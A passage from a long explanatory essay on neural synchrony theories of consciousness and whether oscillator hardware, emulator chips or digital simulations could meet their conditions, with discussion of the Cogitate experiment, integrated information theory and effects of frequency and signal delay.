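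Crick and Koch's theory also claimed less than people often assume. Its basic requirement was that neurons fire in a correlated way, and oscillation was only the easiest way to achieve this. They tentatively added a "fleeting" awareness of the unattended parts of the scene, which would not need temporary binding. In the theory, synchrony was therefore necessary, at most, for awareness of what a person is attending to.

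In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) gave up the idea that synchronized firing is sufficient for consciousness. They described coalitions, groups of neurons whose members support one another and compete with rival groups. The winning coalition determines what a person is aware of, and synchrony probably helps a new coalition to win. A single bar in an otherwise empty visual field might produce a coalition that has no rivals and so doesn't need synchrony, and a coalition that has already won might keep going without it. On this view synchrony is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, but it can contribute by affecting which coalition wins.

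### Synchrony as a way of sending signals

Wolf Singer, whose laboratory made many of the cat recordings, and Rodolfo Llinás also argued that gamma rhythms bind features. In *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, Singer (2015) describes the cortex as assembling distant areas into temporary networks "on the fly". The anatomical connections stay the same while the groups of neurons that fire in step change with attention and the task. He warns that most evidence linking neural activity to behaviour is correlational, so a rhythm could be a by-product of some hidden process.

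Valdas Noreika's commentary on Singer, *Is gamma band synchrony sufficient and necessary for consciousness?*, discusses an experiment in which gamma synchrony across the brain increased only when people perceived the words they were shown. Noreika takes this synchrony to mark the moment when the brain first binds something attended and expected. Other processes would then have to keep the experience going, and some experiences might never involve gamma synchrony. He therefore concludes that gamma synchrony is neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness.

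Pascal Fries's hypothesis of communication through coherence often appears alongside these theories, but it is a theory of signalling. *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (Hunt and Schooler, 2019) quotes his 2015 version. According to Fries, a group of neurons becomes more and then less excitable over each cycle of its rhythm. Spikes from a group in step with it arrive when it is ready to respond, while spikes from other groups arrive at random points in the cycle and have less effect. The first input to succeed also triggers inhibition that blocks competing inputs. Synchrony thus determines which signals get through. Fries also proposes that beta rhythms (slower than gamma) carry the influence of attention, gamma rhythms carry the selected signal, and a theta rhythm of 4 hertz repeatedly resets the gamma.

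This mechanism explains how synchrony could affect what a brain does, and a theory of consciousness can include that explanation, but the mechanism doesn't determine which signals a person experiences. The mechanism also works with one-way influence, since the winning input sets the rhythm of the receiving group.

### Shared resonance

Hunt and Schooler make a much bolder claim. They start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a trace of experience. They argue that the tiny experiences of neighbouring things can combine into one mind when those things settle into a shared rhythm, or resonate, because resonance lets them exchange information faster.

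The size of the resulting mind depends on how far a signal travels in one cycle, which is its speed divided by its frequency. For gamma waves, Hunt and Schooler use 10 metres per second and 40 hertz, which gives 25 centimetres. That is longer than a human brain, so by this measure a gamma rhythm could unite a whole brain. Their figures for beta waves, 0.23 metres per second and 25 hertz, give less than a centimetre, which is too short to do so.

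If panpsychism is true, shared resonance is nearly sufficient for a combined mind. Taken literally, the theory seems to imply that two clocks on a beam have a joint experience, because they are close together, coupled and locked. Hunt and Schooler exclude boulders and piles of sand as mere aggregates whose parts exchange information too slowly, but they give no minimum speed. Hunt confirms in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* that the theory covers all physical structures, living or not. Hardware could therefore satisfy the theory quite easily, but anyone who rejects panpsychism has little reason to expect locked oscillators to have experiences.

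Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory makes the weaker claim that resonance is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Hunt and Schooler quote him as holding that "all conscious states are resonant states" but that some resonant states are not conscious.

### Electromagnetic fields

Every firing neuron slightly disturbs the electromagnetic field around it. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) proposes that this field, rather than the brain's matter, is the physical basis of consciousness. Neurons hold information in separate places, and the field combines it across the whole brain.

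*Carving Nature at Its Joints* explains that synchrony matters in this theory because waves in step reinforce one another and waves out of step tend to cancel. If N equal waves meet at one point, the combined wave is N × r times as high as a single one, where r is the order parameter used for Kuramoto's oscillators. For 10,000 waves, the combined wave is 10,000 times as high if they are in step and typically about 100 times as high if their phases are random. Two equal groups locked half a cycle apart have an r of 0 and cancel completely. The cause of the synchrony makes no difference, because an outside pacemaker that produced the same firing would also produce the same field.

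*Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* supports the theory with recordings in which neurons fired in step when an animal attended to a stimulus and out of step when it did not. But the animal's awareness was assumed, and attention alone may explain the result.

Susan Pockett developed a similar theory at about the same time. Her outline, *The Nature of Consciousness*, links particular smells, sounds and sights to identifiable electromagnetic patterns in the brain. An important difference, according to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, is that consciousness accompanies the patterns but has no effects in Pockett's theory, while it plays a causal role in McFadden's.

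### Rhythms in flies and jellyfish

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a more cautious hypothesis that does not depend on panpsychism. He distinguishes the spikes that pass between neurons from slower electrical rhythms that span large parts of the brain. The rhythms consist of ions moving back and forth across cell membranes, and spikes and rhythms affect each other. He suggests that the rhythms organize and unify the neurons' activity, and that this contributes to felt experience.

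Many neuroscientists think such rhythms are a by-product of brain activity and have no function. Neurons may oscillate because of the way cells work, and then synchronize as pendulum clocks do. Bees, flies and octopuses have rhythms similar to human ones, and even jellyfish-like animals, which have nerves but no brain, have simple ones. On its own, the presence of rhythms in such different animals could support the sceptics, because it suggests that nervous systems oscillate whatever they are doing.

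Godfrey-Smith gives more weight to the fact that the rhythms vary with features related to consciousness, such as sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in flies, bees and octopuses as well as in people. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues could tell from a fly's beta rhythm which of several objects the fly was attending to. When they used a reward circuit in the fly's brain to draw its attention to an object it would normally find less interesting, the beta rhythm changed too.

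That experiment altered attention and observed the rhythm, but Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that doing the reverse would be more convincing. Work on human memory comes closer to this, because people did better on memory tasks when researchers used an electrical device on the scalp to make a slow brain rhythm more synchronized. This is evidence that a rhythm can affect what a brain does, but the tasks tested memory rather than consciousness.

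He also offers what he calls a speculative argument from everyday experience. At any moment, a person experiences a mood, background sounds and the feel of the body as well as the object of attention. Large-scale rhythms that many influences modify at once seem to him to have the right structure to explain this.

Godfrey-Smith thinks jellyfish-like animals are probably not conscious even though they have rhythms, so on his view having a rhythm is not sufficient for consciousness. He does not say outright that rhythms are necessary, but calls them "part of the story", perhaps alongside other features of living cells. He thinks an artificial system with the right rhythms would need parts whose sizes and shapes affect those rhythms, and something like cell membranes at its nodes. He knows of no such hardware.

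### Six conditions to check on a device

Between them, these theories suggest six conditions that an engineer could test:

1. Real oscillation. Some physical quantity in the device, such as a voltage or a magnetization, rises and falls at the rhythm in question. A probe can show this. (Whether a calculated rhythm could also count is a separate question.)
2. Mutual coupling. The oscillators keep their common rhythm by acting on one another. To test this, the engineer switches off any shared outside signal and sees whether the lock survives, then disturbs each oscillator in turn and sees whether the others respond.
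3. Changing groups. Which oscillators lock together depends on what the device is representing. If the engineer changes the input and leaves the couplings alone, different groups should form and the old ones should dissolve.
4. Frequency or timescale. The rhythm lies within a stated range, such as 40 to 70 hertz, or the groups form within a stated time. Crick and Koch guess that becoming conscious of something simple takes 50 to 250 milliseconds.
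5. Effect. Synchrony changes what the device does next. The engineer shifts the oscillators' phases relative to one another, keeps their frequencies and amplitudes the same, and looks for a change in later behaviour.
6. Extent. The shared rhythm reaches distant parts of the device, or the oscillators all contribute to one physical field. Measuring the phases at distant points, or the field itself, would settle this.

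The table leaves out Fries, whose hypothesis is not about consciousness. Singer's row describes how he thinks the brain binds information together.

| Theory | Real oscillation | Mutual coupling | Changing groups | Frequency | Effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch, 1990 | Probably | Possibly through a hub | Yes | Probably 40–70 Hz | Yes | Several brain areas |
| Crick and Koch, 2003 | Helpful only | Not stated | Yes, as coalitions | None required | Helps a coalition win | Widespread coalitions |
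| Singer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several bands | Yes | Distant brain areas |
| Hunt and Schooler | Yes | Yes | Yes, in brains | No fixed range | Faster exchange of information | Limited by signal speed |
| McFadden | As a source of the field | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, through the field | One shared field |
| Pockett | As a source of the field | No | Patterns differ between experiences | Not stated | No | One shared field |
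| Godfrey-Smith | Yes | Not stated | Rhythms come and go | No single range | Yes | Large parts of the brain |

Every theory in the table involves activity spread over a wide area, but field theories do not require mutual coupling. The 1990 theory is an intermediate case because its neurons may be coupled indirectly, through a hub. Crick and Koch cite a mathematical analysis in which neurons lock fastest through such a hub, and they suggest the thalamus or the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex, for this role. Both receive signals from the areas they would coordinate, so the neurons would still influence one another. In an Ising machine, by contrast, the oscillators do not influence the second-harmonic signal that drives them.

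### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium ran the main direct test of predictions about synchrony, published in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The test compared two theories that are not themselves synchrony theories. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and later extended by him and Koch, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part.

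Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each while watching for occasional targets. The teams scanned 120 people with functional MRI, recorded the magnetic fields of 102 people's brains, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 people with epilepsy.

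Integrated information theory predicted gamma synchrony between areas that specialize in faces or objects and the first visual areas of the cortex, V1 and V2, for as long as the person saw the picture. The researchers tested this by measuring how steady the phase difference was between recording sites. They found synchrony, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred only at 2 to 25 hertz. Most of it arose because both areas responded when the picture appeared, not because they influenced each other.

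Workspace theory predicted a brief link with the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared, which this test did not support either. A second, exploratory measure compared the strength of signals instead of their phase. In the electrode recordings, it showed brief gamma-band links with the prefrontal cortex at about the predicted time. The links between object areas and V1 and V2 were also brief, so the sustained connection was still missing.

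Ferrante and colleagues call the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. The theory's supporters could argue that the measurements were too sparse, since only 12 electrodes lay in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The electrode evidence was also fairly weak, favouring the absence of sustained gamma synchrony by factors of 1.15 to 4.9, where 1 means no evidence either way. The magnetic recordings gave factors above 3, but noise makes phase hard to measure from outside the skull. Supporters could also keep the theory's mathematics and revise their view of which brain areas matter.

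Integrated information theory passed another test, because some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture. Workspace theory failed the corresponding test, which required a second burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared. The consortium declined to give an overall verdict, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

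The result does not refute synchrony theories as a group. Ferrante and colleagues note that synchrony theory does not make the prediction that failed. The participants saw one clear picture at a time, and Crick and Koch's 2003 account allows for little or no synchrony in that case. The result counts more strongly against their 1990 theory, which gave reason to expect at least brief gamma synchrony between visual areas, because the phase measure found none. It would count most strongly against a theory that equates seeing with sustained gamma synchrony across the visual cortex.

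The study did not record from single neurons, which would give a closer view of synchronized firing. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

### Synchrony without consciousness

Epileptic seizures show that synchrony alone is not sufficient for consciousness. Neurons fire in step over large areas during many seizures, yet the person may lose consciousness, as *Carving Nature at Its Joints* acknowledges, although it defends a theory that relies on synchrony. Gamma synchrony can also persist or increase under anaesthesia. Conscious vision may not require a distinct gamma rhythm either, since people clearly see many natural images that evoke none in the visual cortex.

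Hunt and Schooler reply that synchrony has to occur at the right level. In an absence seizure, a short lapse of awareness, small groups of neurons may lock together while larger networks lose their distinct rhythms. They admit that researchers disagree about whether this happens. They also need a way to identify the right level beforehand, since otherwise they could explain away any brain that is synchronized but unconscious.

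The answer is simpler for theories that require the synchronized groups to change. If a seizure locks a large area of the brain into one rhythm whatever the person is looking at, the pattern of synchrony no longer differs between seeing a face and seeing a chair.

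## Simulated oscillation and real oscillation

Synchrony theorists write mainly about brains, where every oscillation is physical, so they often leave open whether a calculated rhythm would count. The case for treating oscillator hardware differently from a simulation has four steps:

1. Some theories make synchronized oscillation a condition of consciousness, and they mean the oscillation of something physical, such as a voltage.
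2. A digital computer that runs a model of coupled oscillators contains only simulated phases, stored as numbers.
3. Coupled oscillators in hardware physically synchronize.
4. Oscillator hardware can therefore meet a condition that the digital computer cannot.

The conclusion concerns only one condition, so it does not show that the hardware is conscious. If synchrony is not necessary for consciousness, as Crick and Koch held in 2003, step 4 could be true without giving the hardware any real advantage.

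Few people would dispute step 3, at least for networks that keep their common rhythm without an injected signal. The serious objections are to steps 1 and 2.

### The rhythm or its effects

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, for example, would be whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and avoidance, whether in neurons or in anything else. Computational functionalism adds that performing the right computation is enough to have a mental state. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, notes that people seldom distinguish the two views. A functionalist can hold that what matters is how a machine's physical parts are organized, in which case running the right algorithm might not be enough.

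A functionalist can object to step 1 that synchrony matters in these theories only because of what it does, so another mechanism that does the same thing would serve as well. In Crick and Koch's 1990 theory, synchrony marks which features belong together and makes the marked neurons more effective. A program could attach the same number to "red" and "round" and give features with that number priority in memory. In Fries's hypothesis, synchrony determines which signals get through, and a digital switch can do that too.

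The objection is weaker against field theories. McFadden identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, so by his account a mechanism that did the same job without the field would lack consciousness. In Pockett's theory, consciousness has no effects, so there is no role for another mechanism to fill.

Godfrey-Smith replies that a computer can perform calculations that represent oscillations, but that this differs from having the rhythms as part of the machine. He claims that a brain and a computer do different things inside, however someone programs the computer. He does not think that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and still differ in consciousness. He grants that the firing of neurons can have a kind of physical reality in computer hardware, but the slower electrical rhythms are much harder to transfer.

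He and the functionalist therefore agree that organization matters but disagree about how finely to describe it. His reply shows that the simulation lacks something, but not whether the missing thing matters.

In a well-known thought experiment used to argue for functionalism, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with digital chips that respond in the same way. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that the person's experience would not change. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) contrasts this with Mazviita Chirimuuta's objection that a perfect replacement for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it.

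Even if Chalmers is right, his argument gives limited support to the idea that a simulated brain would be conscious. Each replacement chip would have to send its signals at the right moments, so a brain made entirely of these chips would still have parts that fire in step. A simulation would replace all the chips with one processor that calculates what they would have done. Someone could accept that consciousness survives the gradual replacement but deny that it survives this further change.

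### Why a computer's clock is the wrong oscillation

Digital computers contain real oscillations, because huge numbers of their circuits switch in time with a clock signal. If the theories require physical oscillation, why doesn't this switching already satisfy them?

The answer depends on what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, draw on Chalmers's account, in which the system's physical states must correspond to the states of the computation and change as the computation requires. The match must also hold for other inputs and after disturbances, because otherwise almost any system would count as carrying out every computation. John Searle argued that the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor, since an observer could pair the wall's states with the program's.

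A program can model two coupled clocks by storing their phase difference as a number. The number settles if the modelled coupling is strong enough and keeps changing if it is too weak. The processor's clock signal runs at the same rate in both cases, so the modelled coupling affects only the stored number, and the part of the computer that stores it does not oscillate.

This answer is less clear-cut if the program stores the full phase of each clock, for example as a binary fraction of a cycle. The leading bit is then 0 for the first half of every simulated cycle and 1 for the second half, so a voltage in the computer's memory rises and falls with the model. Step 2 therefore does not hold for every simulation.

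Brinz gives a stricter test. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate must also have the measurable properties that the model describes, and those properties must change through the same causal processes. In his example, a model of a forest fire, matches on a chessboard duplicate the fire if each burning match lights its neighbours. If students instead light and remove candles according to the model's rules, the burning is real but does not spread by itself. A computer running the model has neither the burning nor the spreading.

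The stored state of a simulated oscillator fails both parts of this test. First, the voltages in memory do not vary regularly with the phase. With eight bits per phase, a change from 178.6 to 180 degrees flips all eight bits, while a change from 0 to 180 degrees flips only one. Second, the memory cells for two coupled oscillators have no more contact with each other than the cells for two uncoupled ones.

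Brinz points out that the same calculation can represent quite different things. The forest-fire program, for example, could equally represent an infection spreading between patients. The calculation alone does not determine whether its numbers represent trees or patients. Nor does it determine whether they represent phases, which counts against the possible reply that the program creates virtual oscillators with virtual phases.

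### From coupled oscillators to a simulator

Some machines fall between coupled clocks and an ordinary program. The square waves in Haverkort and Todri-Sanial's digital network, for example, are real voltages, but they switch in clocked steps and arithmetic sets their phases.

Gonul and Taskin (2026), in *An ASIC Emulated Oscillator Ising/Potts Machine Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, move further from physical oscillation. They designed a chip with 400 processing elements, each representing one oscillator and storing its phase as an 8-bit number. At every tick of a 200-megahertz clock, each element reads the phases of up to eight neighbours and adjusts its own using a simplified version of Kuramoto's equation, which replaces the sine with +1 or −1 depending on which oscillator is ahead. A run of 1,000 steps takes 5 microseconds. In simulations of the chip's layout, the average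 cut on max-cut problems was 98.4 per cent of the best possible.

The equation for the modelled oscillators has no term for natural frequency. Each number is a phase relative to a shared rhythm that no part of the chip produces, so the numbers barely change once the phases settle. The chip's clock keeps running, but nothing on the chip cycles at the frequency of the modelled oscillators.

*DROID* is a program for an ordinary computer. It calculates when the voltage in each ring oscillator rises or falls, and how much each coupler delays or advances that moment. It takes the size of each shift from tables based on detailed circuit simulations. On 250 problems, each run 100 times, its answers had nearly the same distribution as a real chip's.

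| System | What cycles at the oscillators' rhythm | How one oscillator affects another |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled ring oscillators | The voltage in each ring | Current through a coupler |
| Digital network | One-bit outputs, in clocked steps | Arithmetic that shifts a stored phase |
| Emulator chip | Nothing, once the phases settle | Phase numbers sent along dedicated wires |
| *DROID* | Nothing in a steady rhythm | A processor that updates stored times |

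Because the program's solutions match the real chip's, an engineer who saw only the solutions could not reliably tell whether physical synchrony had produced them.

Two objections to computers usually go together, but only the first clearly applies to the emulator chip. The first is that nothing in a computer oscillates in the right way. The second is that its parts have no fixed jobs, since the same processor handles every variable in turn and the data move around in memory. Shiller uses the word "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of an algorithm. He quotes Chalmers's suggestion that each variable in a computation should have its own physical region, although Chalmers did not fully endorse this as a requirement. The emulator chip meets this condition well, because every simulated phase has its own register and every coupling has its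 own wires, but *DROID* does not. The emulator chip might therefore satisfy a theory that requires only dedicated, interacting parts, but it would not satisfy one that requires a physical rhythm.

Field theories would probably accept the digital network but not the emulator chip. The network's outputs are real voltages, and their combined field depends on their phases, regardless of what sets those phases. The emulator chip also produces a field, but that field does not rise and fall in the pattern the chip calculates. A processor's clock is an awkward case for these theories because it produces a strong and orderly field. Their supporters could reply that this field carries almost no information about what the computer is doing.

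Singer's theory and Hunt and Schooler's both require oscillators to keep their common rhythm by acting on one another. Only the coupled rings clearly do this, since a single clock sets the frequency of the digital network. The digital network is a borderline case for Crick and Koch's 1990 theory, because its outputs switch together but their timing affects what happens next only through a calculation. Godfrey-Smith would probably reject even the coupled rings, because they have nothing like cell membranes.

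A computational functionalist could accept all four systems if they carried out the right kind of computation, which solving max-cut presumably is not. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories by the level of description each treats as critical, such as behaviour, computation or internal causal structure. It treats a demand for a particular physical substrate as an extra constraint on how a system may realize its organization. Step 1 is such a constraint, and people who agree on everything these machines do can still disagree about whether to impose it.

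### Replaying a recording

Suppose an engineer records the motion of two phase-locked pendulum clocks, then uses motors to move each pendulum exactly as it moved in the recording. The pendulums still physically oscillate, with the same phases and the same order parameter r as before. But the motors have replaced the clocks' influence on each other, so if someone stops one pendulum, the other carries on unaffected.

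Under theories that require mutual coupling, the replayed clocks would no longer have the right kind of synchrony. Under field theories, a replayed brain would have the same status as the original if the replay produced the same field. The two kinds of theory therefore differ on replay, although both imply that calculated rhythms are not enough.

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a simulated network of five neurons that all fire in response to green light, but not to red or blue. The researchers recorded every neuron's voltage during green light and played the recording back in two ways. One overwrote each neuron's voltage, which cut the neurons off from one another. The other used a clamp, a device that monitors a neuron and injects current only when its voltage departs from the recording.

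When the researchers showed the network red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it green light, the clamp injected no current because the neurons' firing already matched the recording. The neurons influenced one another just as they would have without the clamp, but the network could no longer have responded differently to another colour.

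The clamp poses a problem for computational functionalism. A computation includes what the system would do with other inputs, so switching on the clamp changes the computation. If consciousness depends on the computation, a device that doesn't change the brain's activity could alter or end consciousness.

Mutual coupling, which some synchrony theories require, can similarly mean either that oscillators actually influence each other or that they would respond if one were disturbed. Two clamped oscillators that happen to follow the recording meet the first requirement because they still act on each other, but they fail the second because the clamp would immediately cancel any response. Engineers usually test for mutual coupling by disturbing one oscillator and watching the others, so they measure the response to a disturbance.

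The pure case may be impossible to build from real oscillators. Noise makes their phases wander, and that noise would never match the noise in the recording, so the clamp would constantly have to cancel the new noise and restore the old. An engineer could therefore detect the replay in any actual device by measuring the current from the clamp, although the puzzle remains as a question of principle.

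### Physical causal structure

Integrated information theory gives a different reason for denying consciousness to simulations. It bases consciousness on how much a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole, and does not separately require oscillation. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), including Tononi and Koch, applied the theory to pairs of small systems in which one, a basic stored-program computer, perfectly simulates the other. They found that, according to the theory, the two could be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, regardless of what the simulated system did.

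*Only what exists can cause* (2022) compares four logic gates that form a single integrated system with a 117-gate computer that reproduces their behaviour. The computer as a whole has zero integration, because its causal powers reduce to those of its parts. Its memory registers and clock do form small integrated units, but these would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. On this theory, too, a computer's clock has the wrong kind of physical reality, because its causal structure is unrelated to the simulated system.

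The theory can also distinguish systems whose overall behaviour is identical from moment to moment. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three coin-counting systems, each made of three binary units. The systems go through the same overall changes of state, but they are wired differently and so have different causal structures. Similarly, a pair of oscillators with one-way coupling can have the same phase difference as a pair with mutual coupling, but one oscillator in the one-way pair has no effect on the other, so that pair is not an integrated whole.

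These results support step 4 only indirectly. They would favour oscillator hardware because its parts affect one another in both directions, and hardware with the same causal structure but no rhythm would do just as well. The result for the 117-gate computer also may not apply to the emulator chip, whose elements are connected directly to their neighbours. Someone would have to analyse that chip's own gates.

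According to the theory, the clamp greatly reduces the network's integration during the replay, even while it injects no current, because it removes the alternatives that make up the network's causal structure. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes this as counterintuitive but consistent. The theory concerns what a system can do rather than what it is doing, so a brain in which every neuron is silent can still be highly integrated.

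### The functionalist reply

In Kanai and Ma's view, what matters for consciousness is whether a system has the same internal causal organization as a brain, including how each part would respond if someone interfered with another part. They accept that matching a brain's inputs and outputs is not enough, and neither is being described as a model of a brain. Calling what a computer runs a simulation doesn't settle whether the computer has this organization.

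Their example has two binary variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, or its opposite if u is 1. If x starts at 1, y starts at 0 and the input stays at 0, the two values swap at every step, so the system oscillates with its parts in antiphase. If someone sets y to 1 while x is 1, swapping changes nothing and both values stay at 1.

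A machine with one lasting register for each variable behaves the same way after any such interference, so Kanai and Ma count it as having the same organization. They reject a circuit that calculates every step in a different place, because no single part plays the role of y over time. They also reject a device that replays a recording, because it would keep alternating whatever anyone did to the original variables. The emulator chip has one lasting register per phase, so by this standard it is a better candidate than *DROID*, although both would need a full analysis.

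Kanai and Ma also question how units are chosen in integrated information theory. Findlay and colleagues analyse a computer gate by gate, but a computer's organization might be clearer in terms of combinations of gates. The theory also assumes that a system is conscious at only one level of detail, the one at which it is most integrated. Without that assumption, a simulated brain could be conscious at a coarser level even if the gates beneath it had a trivial structure. Kanai and Ma show that the theory's conclusion about simulations depends on this assumption, though they do not claim to have refuted it.

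Kanai and Ma challenge sceptics to name the structure that a simulation lacks. A synchrony theorist can answer that it lacks a physical rhythm that the parts maintain by acting on one another. Kanai and Ma allow that electromagnetic fields or continuous dynamics could be essential, in which case an ordinary digital simulation may fail. Their reply therefore doesn't refute the four-step argument, but it makes the argument depend mostly on step 1.

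Establishing step 1 would require evidence that consciousness changes when the physical rhythm changes but its effects on the rest of the brain stay the same. Such evidence is very hard to obtain, because people report their experiences through the same brain processes that the rhythm affects. More evidence that brain rhythms have effects would not be enough. It would count against the view that rhythms are a mere by-product, but it is compatible with functionalism, because another mechanism might reproduce those effects.

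## Whether frequency and timescale matter

Even if consciousness needs a physical rhythm, oscillator hardware could have the wrong one, because most of it runs far faster than a brain. A 40-hertz gamma rhythm takes 25 milliseconds per cycle. A vanadium dioxide circuit at 100 megahertz takes 10 nanoseconds, which is 2.5 million times faster, and a spin Hall array at 26.2 gigahertz is about 655 million times faster than the gamma rhythm.

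### Changing every rate together

The equation for coupled oscillators has no preferred speed. With Kᵢⱼ for the influence of oscillator j on oscillator i, it is

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Multiplying every natural frequency and every coupling by the same number, s, makes the right-hand side s times as large, so every phase changes s times as fast. The network still passes through the same phases in the same order and settles into the same pattern. The two clocks that locked 30 degrees apart when their frequency difference and coupling were both 1 would still do so if both values were 2.5 million, but 2.5 million times sooner. If consciousness depends only on which oscillators lock and in what pattern, speed does not matter.

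Engineers can slow a real vanadium dioxide network by enlarging every capacitor, including those that couple the oscillators. If all the capacitors grow by the same factor, the whole network slows by that factor. Pergament and colleagues' pair of oscillators ran at about 6.7 kilohertz with capacitors of 100 nanofarads. With 17 microfarads each, they would run at about 40 hertz, and the smallest coupling capacitor that locked them would grow from 2.5 to about 420 nanofarads. Capacitors of both these larger sizes are ordinary components.

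Designers can slow most silicon oscillators too, by making each stage respond more slowly. Spintronic oscillators are the exception, because a magnet's natural frequency is roughly 28 gigahertz per tesla of magnetic field. Oscillating at 40 hertz would need a total field some 35,000 times weaker than the Earth's.

The rescaling argument works only if everything that affects the phases changes by the same factor, and some things don't.

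### Delays and noise

If a signal takes a time τ to arrive, it carries the phase that its sender had a time τ ago. At frequency f, that phase is out of date by α = 360fτ degrees. For two oscillators with the same natural frequency and weak coupling K, the phase difference p then follows

dp/dt = −2K cos α sin p

With no delay, cos α is 1 and p shrinks to zero. The pull toward zero weakens as the delay grows, and it vanishes when the delay reaches a quarter of a cycle. For delays between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle, cos α is negative and the pair locks in antiphase.

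The table gives the delay for several cases. The brain speeds come from Hunt and Schooler, who list 10 metres per second for gamma waves and 80 to 120 for pulses along nerve fibres. The electrical speed is the one Pollner and colleagues use for their cables. Signals in a chip's wires can be slower, so the chip delays are minimums.

| System | Distance | Signal speed | Delay | Share of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
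| Brain, 40 Hz, gamma wave | 10 cm | 10 m/s | 10 ms | 40% (144°) |
| Brain, 40 Hz, fast fibres | 10 cm | 100 m/s | 1 ms | 4% (14°) |
| Chip, 100 MHz | 1 cm | 200,000 km/s | 0.05 ns | 0.5% (1.8°) |
| Chip, 26.2 GHz | 1 cm | 200,000 km/s | 0.05 ns | 131% (472°) |

If signals travel at 10 metres per second, the simple model predicts that two brain areas 10 centimetres apart would lock in antiphase. But Hunt and Schooler quote the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's observation that beta and gamma waves resynchronize over long distances with very short lags, even though signals crossing synapses should arrive later the farther they travel. They take this as a sign that electric fields carry part of the influence between areas. Fast fibres are a more conventional explanation, since they would delay signals by only 14 degrees of a cycle.

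Signals travel between parts of the 100-megahertz chip in a much smaller fraction of a cycle than a 10-metre-per-second wave takes between brain areas, so the chip differs from a brain in more than speed. It would have to be 80 centimetres across to have the same relative delay, 40 per cent of a cycle, while a 26.2-gigahertz chip would need to be only about 3 millimetres across. Speeding up a full-sized brain 655 million times without changing its relative delays would require signals travelling at 22 times the speed of light, so speed can be irrelevant at that extreme only if the system also shrinks.

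If the frequencies and couplings rise by a factor s and the random disturbances stay the same, noise matters s times less in each cycle. Oscillators of different speeds should therefore be compared by how far their phase wanders per cycle. Behera and colleagues' array, with a linewidth of 25.3 kilohertz at 26.2 gigahertz, keeps a predictable phase for about 13 microseconds, or 330,000 cycles. At 40 hertz, that many cycles would take more than two hours. The coupled vanadium dioxide pair on Bersano and colleagues' chip ran hundreds of thousands of times slower and was far less steady, with a frequency that varied by about a third from cycle to cycle. The array's steadiness is not clearly an advantage for a theory in which synchronized groups must form and dissolve several times a second.

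### A world that keeps its own pace

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature has to work out what is happening in time to act on it. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and a million times slower. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the world, and it was the only one he was willing to call a mind.

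Dennett wrote that if the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor without loss. He therefore accepted the rescaling argument, provided that the surroundings are rescaled too, and did not think that raw speed above some threshold creates anything new. He was writing about intelligent control and set consciousness aside as a separate problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with him and held that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The two positions are compatible if a system can be conscious but too slow to respond to its surroundings.

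Dennett worried about machines that are too slow, whereas oscillator hardware is usually too fast. This is a smaller handicap, because a fast machine can wait, but only by using some slower process. A half-second spoken word spans 20 gamma cycles but 50 million cycles at 100 megahertz, so a network at that speed would settle long before the word ended. Something else would have to store the first syllable until the last one arrived. In Romera and colleagues' sequence detector, slow ramps in the oscillators' currents did this.

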